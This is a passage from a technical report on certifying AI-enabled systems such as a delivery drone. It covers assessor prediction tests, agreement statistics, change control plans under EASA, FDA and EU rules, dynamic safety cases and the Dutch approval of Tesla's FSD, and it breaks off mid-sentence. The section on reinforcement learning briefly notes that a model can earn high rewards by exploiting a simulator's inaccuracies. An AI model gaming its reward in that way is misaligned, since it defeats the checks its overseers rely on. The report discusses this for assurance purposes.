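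A random sample of ordinary situations shows whether assessors understand normal operation. The certifier should add hazardous situations from the safety assessment and cases in which several rules apply at once, such as a person walking in when the clock has nearly run out. None of these should appear as a worked example in the file. Gyevnar and Towers warn that the next action can be easy to guess and may reveal little about longer-term behaviour. The certifier should therefore also ask assessors where the drone will be in a minute, or what change to the scene would make it divert.

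To find out whether the applicant's explanations help people understand the system, the certifier can give the same test to a comparison group with similar training who have the rest of the file but not the explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used this design, randomly assigning 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to go without, then asking them to identify why an agent had failed. An authority may not have 70 engineers available, but a small group can reveal a large effect. The explanations must not state the action that people have to predict.

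A score means little unless the certifier knows what someone could score without understanding the system. The simplest baseline is the score from guessing the most common action every time. If the drone lands in 60 per cent of the scenarios, a person who always answers "land" scores 60 per cent.

**Checking calibration.** An assessor is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Good calibration matters because it lets assessors recognise where they are unsure and ask for more evidence, which overconfident assessors see no reason to do.

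### Forty scenarios for the example drone

One of the drone's assessors takes the test with 40 scenarios, ten of them hazardous. In the hazardous ones, a person, a dummy or an animal is on the landing site or enters it. The certifier uses dummies wherever a landing could hurt someone. The results, all invented, are:

| Scenarios | Correct | Correct if she always answered "land" | Her average confidence |
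|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary | 29 (97%) | 22 (73%) | 86% |
| 10 hazardous | 5 (50%) | 2 (20%) | 90% |
| All 40 | 34 (85%) | 24 (60%) | 87% |

With only 40 scenarios, luck could have affected the score. The Wilson interval gives a range for the share p she would get right over many similar scenarios. With n scenarios and 95 per cent confidence it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

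For p = 0.85 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. The whole interval is above the 60 per cent baseline, so she has clearly learned something about the drone. Her average confidence of 87 per cent is also close to her score of 85 per cent. If the certifier looked only at the bottom row of the table, it would probably pass her.

Her results were different in the hazardous scenarios, where she predicted 5 out of 10 correctly, with an interval from about 24 to 76 per cent. The drone held its position in four of these scenarios, diverted in four and began to land in two. She predicted that it would hold in nine and divert in one. If she had assumed that the drone always holds when someone is there, she would have got four right, one fewer than she did.

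Three of her errors were about the clock, where she expected the drone to wait but it diverted. An assessor who makes this mistake might not ask whether the prepared pad is free after an interrupted landing, or whether the battery will last until the drone reaches it. In the other two cases, the network failed to detect a dummy under a blanket and the drone descended towards it. The certifier must take up these failures with the maker whatever the assessor predicted. Her errors also show that she expected the network to detect people it can miss.

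The average must not decide the result, because it depends on how many easy scenarios the test contains. Suppose the certifier had used 90 ordinary scenarios instead of 30, and she had done equally well on them. Her score would be

(87 + 5) ÷ 100 = 92 per cent,

although she would understand the hazards no better. A test that copied the real mixture of gardens would be worse still, since people are rarely on the landing site. The certifier should set a separate pass mark for hazardous scenarios and not let good results elsewhere make up for failing it.

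Ten hazardous scenarios are too few for such a pass mark. Even ten correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To support an error rate below 10 per cent, an assessor needs about

3 ÷ 0.1 = 30

correct predictions without an error, by the same approximation as for the drone's test flights. The scenarios also have to differ in ways that matter. Thirty versions of the person walking in late would mostly test whether she had understood the clock.

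Calibration needs the same separation. She was too cautious in the ordinary scenarios and far too confident in the hazardous ones, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The Brier score measures this by squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If she gave each hazardous answer 90 per cent confidence, her average score is

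[5 × (0.9 − 1)² + 5 × (0.9 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = 0.41.

Someone who stated 50 per cent confidence every time would score 0.25. She would have done better to admit that she did not know.

Finally, the certifier compares two groups of six engineers. Those given the maker's heat maps and written explanations get 34 of the 40 scenarios right on average, with 87 per cent confidence, compared with 33 right and 74 per cent confidence for those without them. The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the explanations seem to have increased confidence much more than understanding. The certifier decides to rely on the rules, the logs and practice in the simulator, and to repeat the test with new scenarios.

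### Agreement between assessors

Certifiers also ask assessors for judgements that cannot be checked by running the system, such as whether its behaviour was acceptable. Certifiers can instead check whether assessors working independently reach the same conclusion.

The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two assessors judge the drone's behaviour in 40 scenarios. Each finds it unacceptable in two, but not the same two. They agree on 36 cases, or 90 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

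κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Each assessor answers "acceptable" 95 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905,

and

κ = (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The certifier most needs to know that the assessors here do not agree on a single unacceptable case.

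Now suppose they both answer "acceptable" in 26 cases, both answer "unacceptable" in 10, and disagree on the other four, with each answering "acceptable" in two. They still agree on 90 per cent of cases, but chance agreement is only 58 per cent, so kappa is about 0.76. Statisticians call it a paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high. Certifiers should therefore look at the full table of answers as well as kappa.

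*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes minimum levels of agreement between people who certify healthcare robots. For graded judgements by two assessors, it uses weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement of one grade as less serious than one of several grades. For three or more assessors, which it requires for safety-critical judgements, it uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. The proposed minimum is 0.80 for safety-critical judgements and 0.70 for most others, and the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must meet it, which is a strict test. By a common approximation, the interval for the drone assessors' 0.76 runs from 0.54 to 0.98, so they would fail even the 0.70 threshold.

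The proposal has little evidence behind it. Its only result that appears to be measured is a kappa of 0.58 (interval 0.41 to 0.75) for judgements of whether a robot preserves a patient's dignity. Eide and Holt introduce this figure with the word "suppose" but later say that their kappa values come from a pilot study. They say a full study is still needed, with at least three evaluators and five kinds of task. They also work for a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. Certifiers can use the method but should not treat the thresholds as proven.

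Agreement may be low because the question is vague, the file supports two readings, or one assessor knows something the other does not. The assessors should compare their written reasons before changing any answers. Averaging their judgements would hide the cause of the disagreement. If one assessor took "acceptable" to mean that nobody was hurt and the other took it to mean that the drone kept 2 metres away, the certifier needs to define the term. If they disagree because the file does not say how the drone behaves with a dirty lens, the applicant has to provide the missing information.

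If evaluators still cannot agree, Eide and Holt would stop certifying that aspect and set operating conditions for it, such as human supervision. This is reasonable for dignity, which a care worker in the room can protect. It is riskier for the drone, because people who disagree about a hazard may choose conditions that do not control it. Assessors can also agree without understanding the system. Two assessors who both assume that the drone always holds when someone is present would give the same wrong answers to the clock scenarios.

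### Objections to the test

An assessor can correctly predict what a system will do without knowing why. For example, an assessor may predict that the drone will hold over a sunbather and give the reason "it detects people", when the network is actually responding to her shadow. The certifier can check this written reason by running the scene again without the shadow. For a learned component, the certifier should accept "I cannot tell from the file" as a reason, because rejecting it would reward plausible guesses.

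Asking assessors to predict a system's output also differs from their real task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that people's results on such substitute tasks did not predict how well they made actual decisions with an AI's help. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes. A certifier can therefore add a task closer to the real one by giving assessors a file with a known fault, such as the drone's original rules, which kept it descending whatever the camera showed. Assessors who have not seen these rules before should find the fault and refuse to approve them.

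Assessors may also learn the test instead of the system. If the certifier reuses scenarios, assessors will remember the answers, and applicants who find out the questions may write their files to fit them. Each scored test therefore needs new scenarios, and assessors should not see any results until they have given all their answers. Used scenarios are still valuable for training, where assessors can learn from their errors.

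The last objection is that authorities manage without such a test. No certifier appears to require one. None of the nine objectives on explanations for experts in EASA's *Concept Paper* requires a check of whether those experts have understood. The test that Winfield and colleagues describe for the draft IEEE standard does not check this either.

A certifier can test its own staff even if no rule requires it. Aviation authorities already require airline pilots to show their skills in regular simulator checks, however well they know the manuals. A prediction test needs less equipment than these checks, because the applicant's simulator can run most of the scenarios. The test takes engineers' time, so certifiers should use it first for functions whose failure could injure someone.

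Applicants might object that they could lose an approval because of an assessor's weakness. The pattern of errors can help show who has to act. If one assessor out of six misjudges the clock, that assessor needs more practice, but if five do, the maker should explain the rule better or simplify it. In either case the certifier should delay approval until the people who will decide can predict what the drone does when someone is underneath it, but it should not refuse the drone because of the score.

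## Approving systems that change after approval

An assessor who passes the prediction test understands one version of a system. If the example drone's maker trains a new network a month later, some of what she learned may no longer be true of the drones in the air. Before approving a system, certifiers therefore need to decide which changes the applicant may make afterwards and which evidence each change would invalidate.

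### Four kinds of change

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which stays under its designer's direct control, from learning AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. It avoids the common terms "offline" and "online" because "online" could suggest an internet connection. A certifier also needs to know whether the designer will release new versions of a learned component, and whether anything limits what a learning one can become. This gives four cases:

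| Kind of change | In the example drone | Earlier evidence that still holds | Who accepts it for safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | The network stays as approved | All of it, while gardens and people still resemble those in the tests | EASA and the FAA in principle, and regulators of medical devices and machinery |
| Offline retraining | The maker trains a new network and releases it as an update | Evidence about the parts that did not change | The same authorities, through a controlled change process |
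| In-service learning within fixed limits | Each drone adjusts its landing threshold within a set range | Evidence that covers every permitted setting | Not EASA; US medical-device and EU product rules leave room for it |
| Unrestricted in-service learning | Each drone adjusts its network's weights after every flight | Evidence about separate parts, such as the flight controller | Apparently nobody |

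A frozen model can become less safe when its surroundings change. If gardeners start to let their lawns grow long, the drone's old test results will come from a kind of garden that is becoming rare. In its September conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect such drift, as well as falling performance and unexpected behaviour.

In-service learning can preserve some evidence if it is kept within well-chosen limits. Suppose each drone may use its own flights to raise its landing threshold from 0.95 to as much as 0.99, but may never lower it below 0.95. Five images in a row that score at least 0.99 also score at least 0.95, so a drone with the stricter threshold will start to land where a person is lying only if the tested drone would have too. The tested miss rate therefore remains valid as an upper limit, even for a drone whose threshold has settled at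 0.97. But the stricter drone will divert more often, so the assessors would need new evidence that the prepared pad can handle the traffic.

If each drone adjusted its network's weights every night, a fleet of 1,000 drones would have 1,000 different networks the next morning, and repeating the 3,000 landing attempts for each would take three million attempts a day. The training could also reinforce errors. If the software labels a garden as clear whenever a landing sets off no alarm, a landing half a metre from a sunbather that sets off no alarm becomes a training example of a clear garden.

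### Reinforcement learning and in-service learning

A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily go on learning in use, though applicants and assessors sometimes assume it does. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. As EASA describes it, an agent practises in an environment and receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions, and the training adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. Developers usually do this in a simulator. If they then freeze the model, it does not learn in service, just as the drone's image network does not.

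Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper separately excludes reinforcement learning and in-service learning. According to EASA, Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. However, Halldale quotes the agency as saying that its 2025 rule proposal does not permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments.

When a file mentions reinforcement learning, assessors should ask when the parameters last changed and whether anything on board can change them. They can check the answer by comparing the digital fingerprint of the weights before and after a week of flights.

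A frozen model trained this way still raises questions of its own, because the reward takes the place of a specification. Suppose the drone's maker replaces the landing rules with a model trained to earn 1 point for a delivery, lose 1,000 points for landing on a person, and earn nothing for diverting (all invented). If p is the chance that someone is on the site, landing earns more on average than diverting when

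(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 > 0,

which means whenever p is below 1 in 1,001. A perfectly trained model would therefore land in a garden with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a person on the site. The certifier tolerates one such landing in 10 million deliveries, so the reward permits a risk on a single delivery that is thousands of times higher. Assessors can find this error without running the model. They also need to examine the simulator, since a model can earn high rewards by exploiting its inaccuracies, and to test the finished model in real conditions.

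### Which evidence an aviation applicant must renew

EASA's Issue 2 contains a table of the objectives that apply again when an applicant reuses an approved model in changed circumstances. It covers four changes, which for the drone might look like this:

| Change | Example | Main work to repeat | Main work the applicant can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The drone starts to serve another region | Data for the new conditions, most training objectives, and tests on the drone | The description of the model's architecture |
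| Application | The network also has to detect dogs | Everything | Almost nothing |
| Development environment | The maker adopts a newer version of its training software | Training, its tests, and tests on the drone | Data collection and labelling |
| Hardware that runs the model | The drone gets a new chip | Installing the model and testing it on the chip | Data and training |

After any of these changes, the applicant must again meet the objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording, and check that its own tests were adequate. Even switching to a new chip without changing the weights therefore takes considerable work.

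The four changes do not include the most ordinary update, which is retraining the same network for the same task with more images. The closest guidance in Issue 2 covers transfer learning, where a developer starts from a trained model to build one for a new or related task. Nearly all the objectives for data, training and installation then apply again. EASA lets the applicant take credit for the explanation methods used with the original model, but the applicant must add to them for the new one. The drone's maker should expect similar treatment and ask EASA before retraining.

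EASA's rules on change are still proposals. The comment period on its first rule proposal closed in March, and by September 2026 the agency had not answered the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Halldale quotes EASA as saying it intends developers to retrain models offline and introduce updates through controlled and documented processes, with monitoring in use to detect deviations.

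The FAA reaches a similar position by distinguishing learned AI, which is fixed before deployment, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency thinks developers can assure learned AI during design and validation, as they do other systems, Urban Air Mobility News reports. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself, according to JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*. The FAA warns that such systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and may need new rules, active monitoring or recurrent certification (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*). The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing methods and gives applicants no procedure for approval. It recommends small uncrewed aircraft for gaining early experience with AI, so a parcel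 drone is a plausible place to try such methods first.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a change to a device before the developer makes it. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the developer may later make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

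The FDA's plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect each other. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the guidance recommends a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, so a device could keep learning in service, within limits. In 2020, before the law was passed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future changes.

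The EU AI Act has a comparable provision. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning one that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the company determined in advance and described in its technical documentation do not count as substantial. The documentation must also explain how the company will keep the system compliant. If a notified body assessed the system, the company must tell that body about other changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

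The AI Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what a plan should contain. It also lets the makers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to approve their plans. A certifier that adopts such plans should also require outside review, as the FDA does.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, focuses on limiting how machines behave. It requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. The manufacturer sets limits for the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard,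 even during a learning phase. The machine must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year, and software versions, in a log that covers five years.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the maker of a frozen model should ask a notified body whether the term covers its product. Limits are easier to check when they concern movement. For example, an assessor can verify that a robot arm stays inside a fenced area whatever it has learned. Limits of this kind would do little for the drone's network, because no physical boundary can ensure that it detects every person. Aviation law covers the drone in any case.

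The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the Machinery Regulation do not apply yet, so only the FDA's route for approving changes in advance has a record of use.

### A change plan for the example drone

A certifier outside medicine can write a similar plan into its own conditions of approval. The drone's maker wants to retrain its network from time to time to improve its detection of people lying down. It proposes this plan, with invented numbers:

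1. Permitted change. The maker may retrain the network with new images. The network's architecture and task, the landing rules, the threshold of 0.95 and the operational design domain stay the same.
2. Data. Each update uses at least 5,000 new images of at least 500 people, with their sources recorded. The team that trains the network has no access to the test cases.
3. Tests. The maker runs the approved network and the new one on the same 2,000 difficult cases, makes 3,000 new landing attempts in ordinary gardens, and tests the drone's infrared camera on every person the new network misses.
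4. Acceptance limits. The new network has no misses in the 3,000 attempts and no more misses than the approved network in the difficult cases. The infrared camera must stop the landing in every case that the approved network got right and the new one misses.
5. Rollback. The maker releases the update to 20 drones first. Every drone keeps the previous network and can return to it within an hour. One confirmed start of a landing above a person triggers the return for all of them.
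6. Reporting. Two weeks before release, the maker sends the certifier the fingerprint of the new network, the full logs, every case whose result changed, and the results of any networks that failed.

The certifier needs the failed networks because repeated attempts weaken the test. A network that misses 0.1 per cent of people has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent attempts. If the maker trains 20 such networks and gives each a new series, the chance that at least one passes is

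1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The plan should therefore also limit how many networks may take the final test.

Acceptance limits should compare each update with the version the certifier originally approved. If each update were instead allowed one more miss than the previous version, ten updates could add ten misses without breaking the limit.

Rollback depends on records that the maker must keep from the beginning. EASA's guidance on configuration management covers version control, reproducibility and archiving, and includes the data sets and the tools that transformed the data. If the maker has kept the old network but has since changed the software that prepares its images, restoring the network may create an untested combination.

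Unlike the plan above, this one is too vague: "The company may retrain the network to improve its performance, using appropriate data, and will confirm that safety remains acceptable." The company could satisfy it with almost any network, because it does not state which people the network should get better at detecting, which data are appropriate or what result would stop a release.

Assessors can test a plan in two ways before they approve it. They can give two colleagues the same invented test results and ask each whether the update may go ahead. If the colleagues disagree, the plan's limits are unclear. Assessors can also work out the worst network that the plan would allow. If they would not approve that network today, they should not approve the plan. Even a precise plan can fail the second test if it permits many changes at once, because new images, a new camera and a new threshold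 could each pass their own tests and still work badly together.

### An update that looks better

Six months after approval, the maker retrains the network and runs both versions on the 2,000 difficult cases. Each case is a recorded approach to a site with a person on it, and a miss means the drone would start to land. The old network misses 10 and the new one misses 6, so the miss rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent. These numbers are invented. Neither rate applies to ordinary gardens, because the cases are deliberately difficult.

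The case-by-case results are less encouraging:

| | New network detects the person | New network misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old network detects the person | 1,986 | 4 |
| Old network misses the person | 8 | 2 |

The update corrected eight misses and introduced four. If the two networks were equally good, each of the 12 changed cases would be as likely to favour the old one as the new one. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to four would then be

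2 × (1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495) ÷ 2¹² ≈ 0.39,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cases out of 12. So the results are quite compatible with no real improvement at all.

Even if the improvement is real, the assessors know less about the new network's failures than they did about the old one's. An assessor who knew exactly which of the 2,000 people the old network misses could predict that the new network would miss the same ones. She would be right about 1,988 people, or 99.4 per cent, but would identify only two of the six whom the new network misses.

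The change also affects the infrared camera, which serves as a runtime monitor. The assessors had accepted it because it stopped the landing in nine of the old network's ten misses. All four of the new misses involve people on sun-warmed paving, and the camera detects only one of them. It also detects the two people whom both networks miss. The results for the whole drone are therefore:

| | Old network | New network |
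|---|---|---|
| Missed by the network | 10 | 6 |
| Stopped by the infrared camera | 9 | 3 |
| Drone would land on the person | 1 | 3 |

The network has fewer misses, but the drone would land on more people. The numbers are too small to prove that the drone has become more dangerous, but because of them the assessors no longer have a reason to believe that the camera covers the network's weaknesses.

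People who work with a system can suffer from the same effect. In experiments published in 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI adviser more accurate could make the team of human and adviser perform worse, because people had learned when to trust the old version. They proposed penalizing the updated model during training for new errors on cases the previous version got right. The drone's maker could do the same, though it might have to accept slightly more misses in total.

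Under the change plan, the maker cannot release this update, because the camera failed to stop three of the four new misses. It can train another network or apply for an ordinary approval. Either way, the assessors have to decide which evidence they can keep:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof of the landing rules | Keep it if the fingerprint of the code is unchanged |
| Tests of the flight controller | Keep them, but check that the new network is no slower on the drone's chip |
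| The 3,000 landing attempts | Repeat them all |
| The 2,000 difficult cases | Repeat them, and replace any that the maker has used for training |
| Confidence and warnings about unfamiliar images | Repeat the tests, because the same score may now mean something else |
| The infrared camera | Repeat the tests on people the new network misses |
| Heat maps | Discard the old maps; keep the dry run of the tool if the network's design is unchanged |
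| Assessors' prediction test | Repeat the hazardous scenarios with new examples |

A certifier should reopen an approval after retraining, and also when a change falls outside the plan, when the system starts to operate in new conditions, or when experience contradicts an assumption in the safety case. A new safety assessment can raise the assurance level, for example if the maker fits a heavier parcel box. EASA then expects the applicant to meet the additional objectives of the higher level. The applicant may reuse earlier records that are good enough and reconstruct missing ones by reverse engineering.

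### Keeping the safety case up to date

An applicant usually finishes a safety case before approval, so its argument can become outdated even if the system does not change. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers revise throughout a system's life. The developers identify the most important assumptions, monitor data that could contradict them, analyse how new data affect the argument, and respond by changing the system or the case.

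For the drone, one such assumption is that somebody is on the landing site in 1 delivery out of 10,000. The company could, for instance, review a random sample of landing photographs each month and raise an alarm if more than 1 in 5,000 show somebody on the site. If the site is occupied in 1 delivery out of 1,000 in a new customer area, the case should immediately show that the claim "the drone does not land on people" is no longer supported there, and the company should stop deliveries in that area until the claim is supported again.

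Counting accidents would reveal a harmful update far too slowly. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 deliveries a month, and a person is on the site in about ten of them. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, a drone would start to land on one of these people once every 100 months. If an update made the network ten times worse, the company would expect only one such event every ten months. It needs earlier signs, such as images that the network scores as clear while the infrared camera detects a warm shape. This comparison won't reveal people whom both the network and the camera miss, so the company also has to test with dummies.

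*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the October 2026 research agenda, proposes a structure for keeping such evidence together. It concerns vehicles and robots that use foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. Developers would write a contract for each boundary between a learned component and the rest of the system. The contract would state the assumptions, such as sensor quality, response time and operating conditions, and the requirements that the component's output should meet. Developers would give these contracts version numbers and revise them together with the model, the training data, the operating domain and the evidence from use.

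A contract for the drone's network might assume a camera tilt of at most 10 degrees and guarantee a stated miss rate. If a retrained network needed a tilt below 7 degrees, the new contract would conflict with the wind limit in the safety case, and the developers would have to resolve this before release. Under the agenda, foundation models could help draft contracts and find missing assumptions, but their output would require independent checks. The agenda also recommends a runtime monitor with a verified fallback for failures that occur despite the contracts.

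Much of this has not yet been demonstrated. The agenda lists combining evidence from different sources and certifying a system over its whole life among the open challenges. A tool can detect that a tilt limit has changed, but somebody still has to judge whether a new kind of garden undermines the safety argument. There is also no established rule for how much operating data should outweigh a failed test. An automatically updated safety case may be harder to understand than a fixed one. If it changes every night, the assessors who approved it may soon be unable to explain why they consider the drone safe. A certifier can use the idea now for measures and alarms, but should keep dated versions of the safety case that people have read and signed.

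### Who bears the risk

One objection to approving changes in advance, or on the basis of operating data, is that it moves the risk to the public. The company finds failures while the system is flying over people's gardens instead of before release. The company benefits from faster updates, but the people below do not, and they did not agree to take part in a test. The company also collects the data that would show whether something is wrong. A certifier that expects monitoring to catch mistakes may demand less before approval.

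Defenders reply that refusing changes also harms people. A frozen network keeps its known faults, and slow approval may leave a defective version in use for months after the maker has corrected it. A change plan can also be stricter than ordinary practice, since it sets the tests and limits before anyone knows the results. Pilots, who have reason to be wary of automation, also want oversight to continue. Halldale quotes the European Cockpit Association's call for periodic reassessment of AI systems.

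The reply is convincing only if monitoring supplements the evidence gathered before release. In the drone's staged release, twenty drones out of a fleet of 1,000 would make about 2,000 deliveries a month and encounter a person on the landing site roughly once in five months. This exposes few people to the new network, but it also provides almost no data on how often the network fails to detect them, so a month without incidents would be little evidence that the update is safe.

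The maker can learn more by running the new network in the background on all 1,000 drones while the approved one makes the decisions. This would provide about ten encounters with people a month without the new network endangering anyone. At that rate, collecting 3,000 encounters would take 25 years, so the landing attempts with volunteers and dummies have to come first.

The certifier can also restrict the drone as soon as operating data contradict the safety case, before anyone has worked out the cause. Even if the data look favourable, it should not relax a limit until the maker has repeated the tests on which that limit is based.

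## Reaching the decision, with cases from road vehicles

Assessors rarely answer every question in an examination, so the certifier has to decide which unanswered questions matter. It can approve the system, approve it for narrower conditions, approve it with a runtime monitor or a duty to report, ask for more evidence, or refuse approval.

### Matching the decision to the gap

| What is missing | Decision | Example from the drone |
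|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects a safety claim | Approve | Nobody knows why the network rejects some empty gardens, which costs deliveries but hurts no one |
| Evidence for part of the operational design domain | Approve for narrower conditions | The maker has no tests in low sun |
| An explanation for a known failure that a separate part can catch | Approve with a monitor | Nobody knows why the network misses some people, but tests show that the infrared camera detects them |
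| Confirmation that only normal use can give | Approve with a reporting duty | The maker has only an estimate of how often people are on the landing site |
| Evidence the applicant could still produce | Ask for more evidence | All the battery tests took place in calm air |
| Evidence for an essential claim that the applicant cannot or will not supply | Refuse | The maker withholds the logs of its failed landings |

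Narrower conditions help only if someone can tell when they no longer hold. The drone can calculate the height of the sun from the time and its own position, but a ban on gardens with long grass would depend on customer reports. A reporting duty is suitable only if the system would stay acceptably safe until someone discovers that an assumption was wrong.

No practical amount of testing can reveal a hazard that the requirements leave out, confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, or show how a network will behave after it changes. In these cases the applicant has to change the design or claim less.

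Further tests by the applicant also do little to repair lost trust. If the applicant left crashes out of one report, the assessors cannot know whether its next report is complete. The certifier should then refuse approval or have someone else repeat the tests it depends on.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Road-vehicle authorities already face these choices with systems that rely largely on neural networks. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority before a vehicle model can go on the road. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards, as the Dutch vehicle authority RDW explains.

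The rules depend on who does the driving. With driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers these systems. An automated driving system does all the driving while it is active. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, new UN rules require it to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

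A certifier has to judge what an automated system's mistakes could cause. For driver assistance, the certifier also has to find out whether drivers can catch those mistakes in time, so it needs evidence about drivers as well as the system.

### The procedure for automated driving systems

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Because these systems are so complex, the rules supplement tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The new UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach, with four main parts:

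1. **Audit of the safety management system.** Assessors examine how the company finds hazards, controls changes and responds to incidents.
2. **Review of the safety case.** They check whether the company's argument and evidence support its claims about this particular system.
3. **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, UN News (2026) reports.
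4. **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer collects data from vehicles in use and reports them to the authority.

The audit covers the company's procedures, so it cannot replace the other parts of the assessment. A company with excellent procedures can still train a network that fails to detect people lying down.

A co-chair of the drafting group described the UN rules as relying more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects reports of the UN sessions. The law firm Sidley describes a parallel global regulation in similar terms in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

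Safety cases suit neural networks because no fixed list of tests could cover everything the networks may encounter. But they leave more to judgement than a test such as measuring a car's braking distance, where two laboratories should get nearly the same number. Two authorities may read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

No authority can grant an approval under Regulation No. 185 yet. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the text in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) formally received it on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by about the end of January 2027.

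### The Dutch examination of Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, is a driver assistance system despite its name. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. Sensors monitor their attention.

RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport authority, explains that the existing rules did not fully apply to an "end-to-end" system, which works as a single unit instead of as separate functions. Tesla therefore used an EU exemption for new technology, under which the applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as the current rules require. Other member states may recognise such an approval, and a committee of all member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

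RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an examination that lasted more than 18 months. RDW tested the system for over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026).

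RDW compared test cars that had the system with recent Tesla models that did not. This is a much fairer comparison than the one Tesla uses in public. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, June 2026) describes a Reuters review of figures that Tesla had presented to the Swedish and Dutch authorities. *为拿FSD欧洲许可，特斯拉被指提交了夸大的安全数据* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article on the same review, explains one of the flaws. Tesla counted only its own crashes that set off an airbag, but compared them with all crashes of American vehicles, including minor ones. If, for illustration, one crash in five set off an airbag, a car that crashed as often as others would look five times safer. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics.

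RDW's own comparison may have a different weakness. Traficom says that Tesla's own drivers carried out the trials in Finland. If trained drivers also supervised the cars in RDW's data, they may have caught mistakes that ordinary owners would miss. RDW does not say in its account whether it allowed for this.

RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. It has described the amount of testing but not the results, and it did not tell Reuters which measures it had used to judge Tesla's data. In its account, RDW does not mention the network's training data or weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined how the network reaches its decisions or only how the car behaved.

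RDW's conclusion also became weaker. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June "at least as safe". Both times it cited the strict monitoring of the driver, and it published no figures for either claim.

By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system available, without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". By the approximation used for the drone's test flights, and if the reports are complete, this supports a rate of such incidents below

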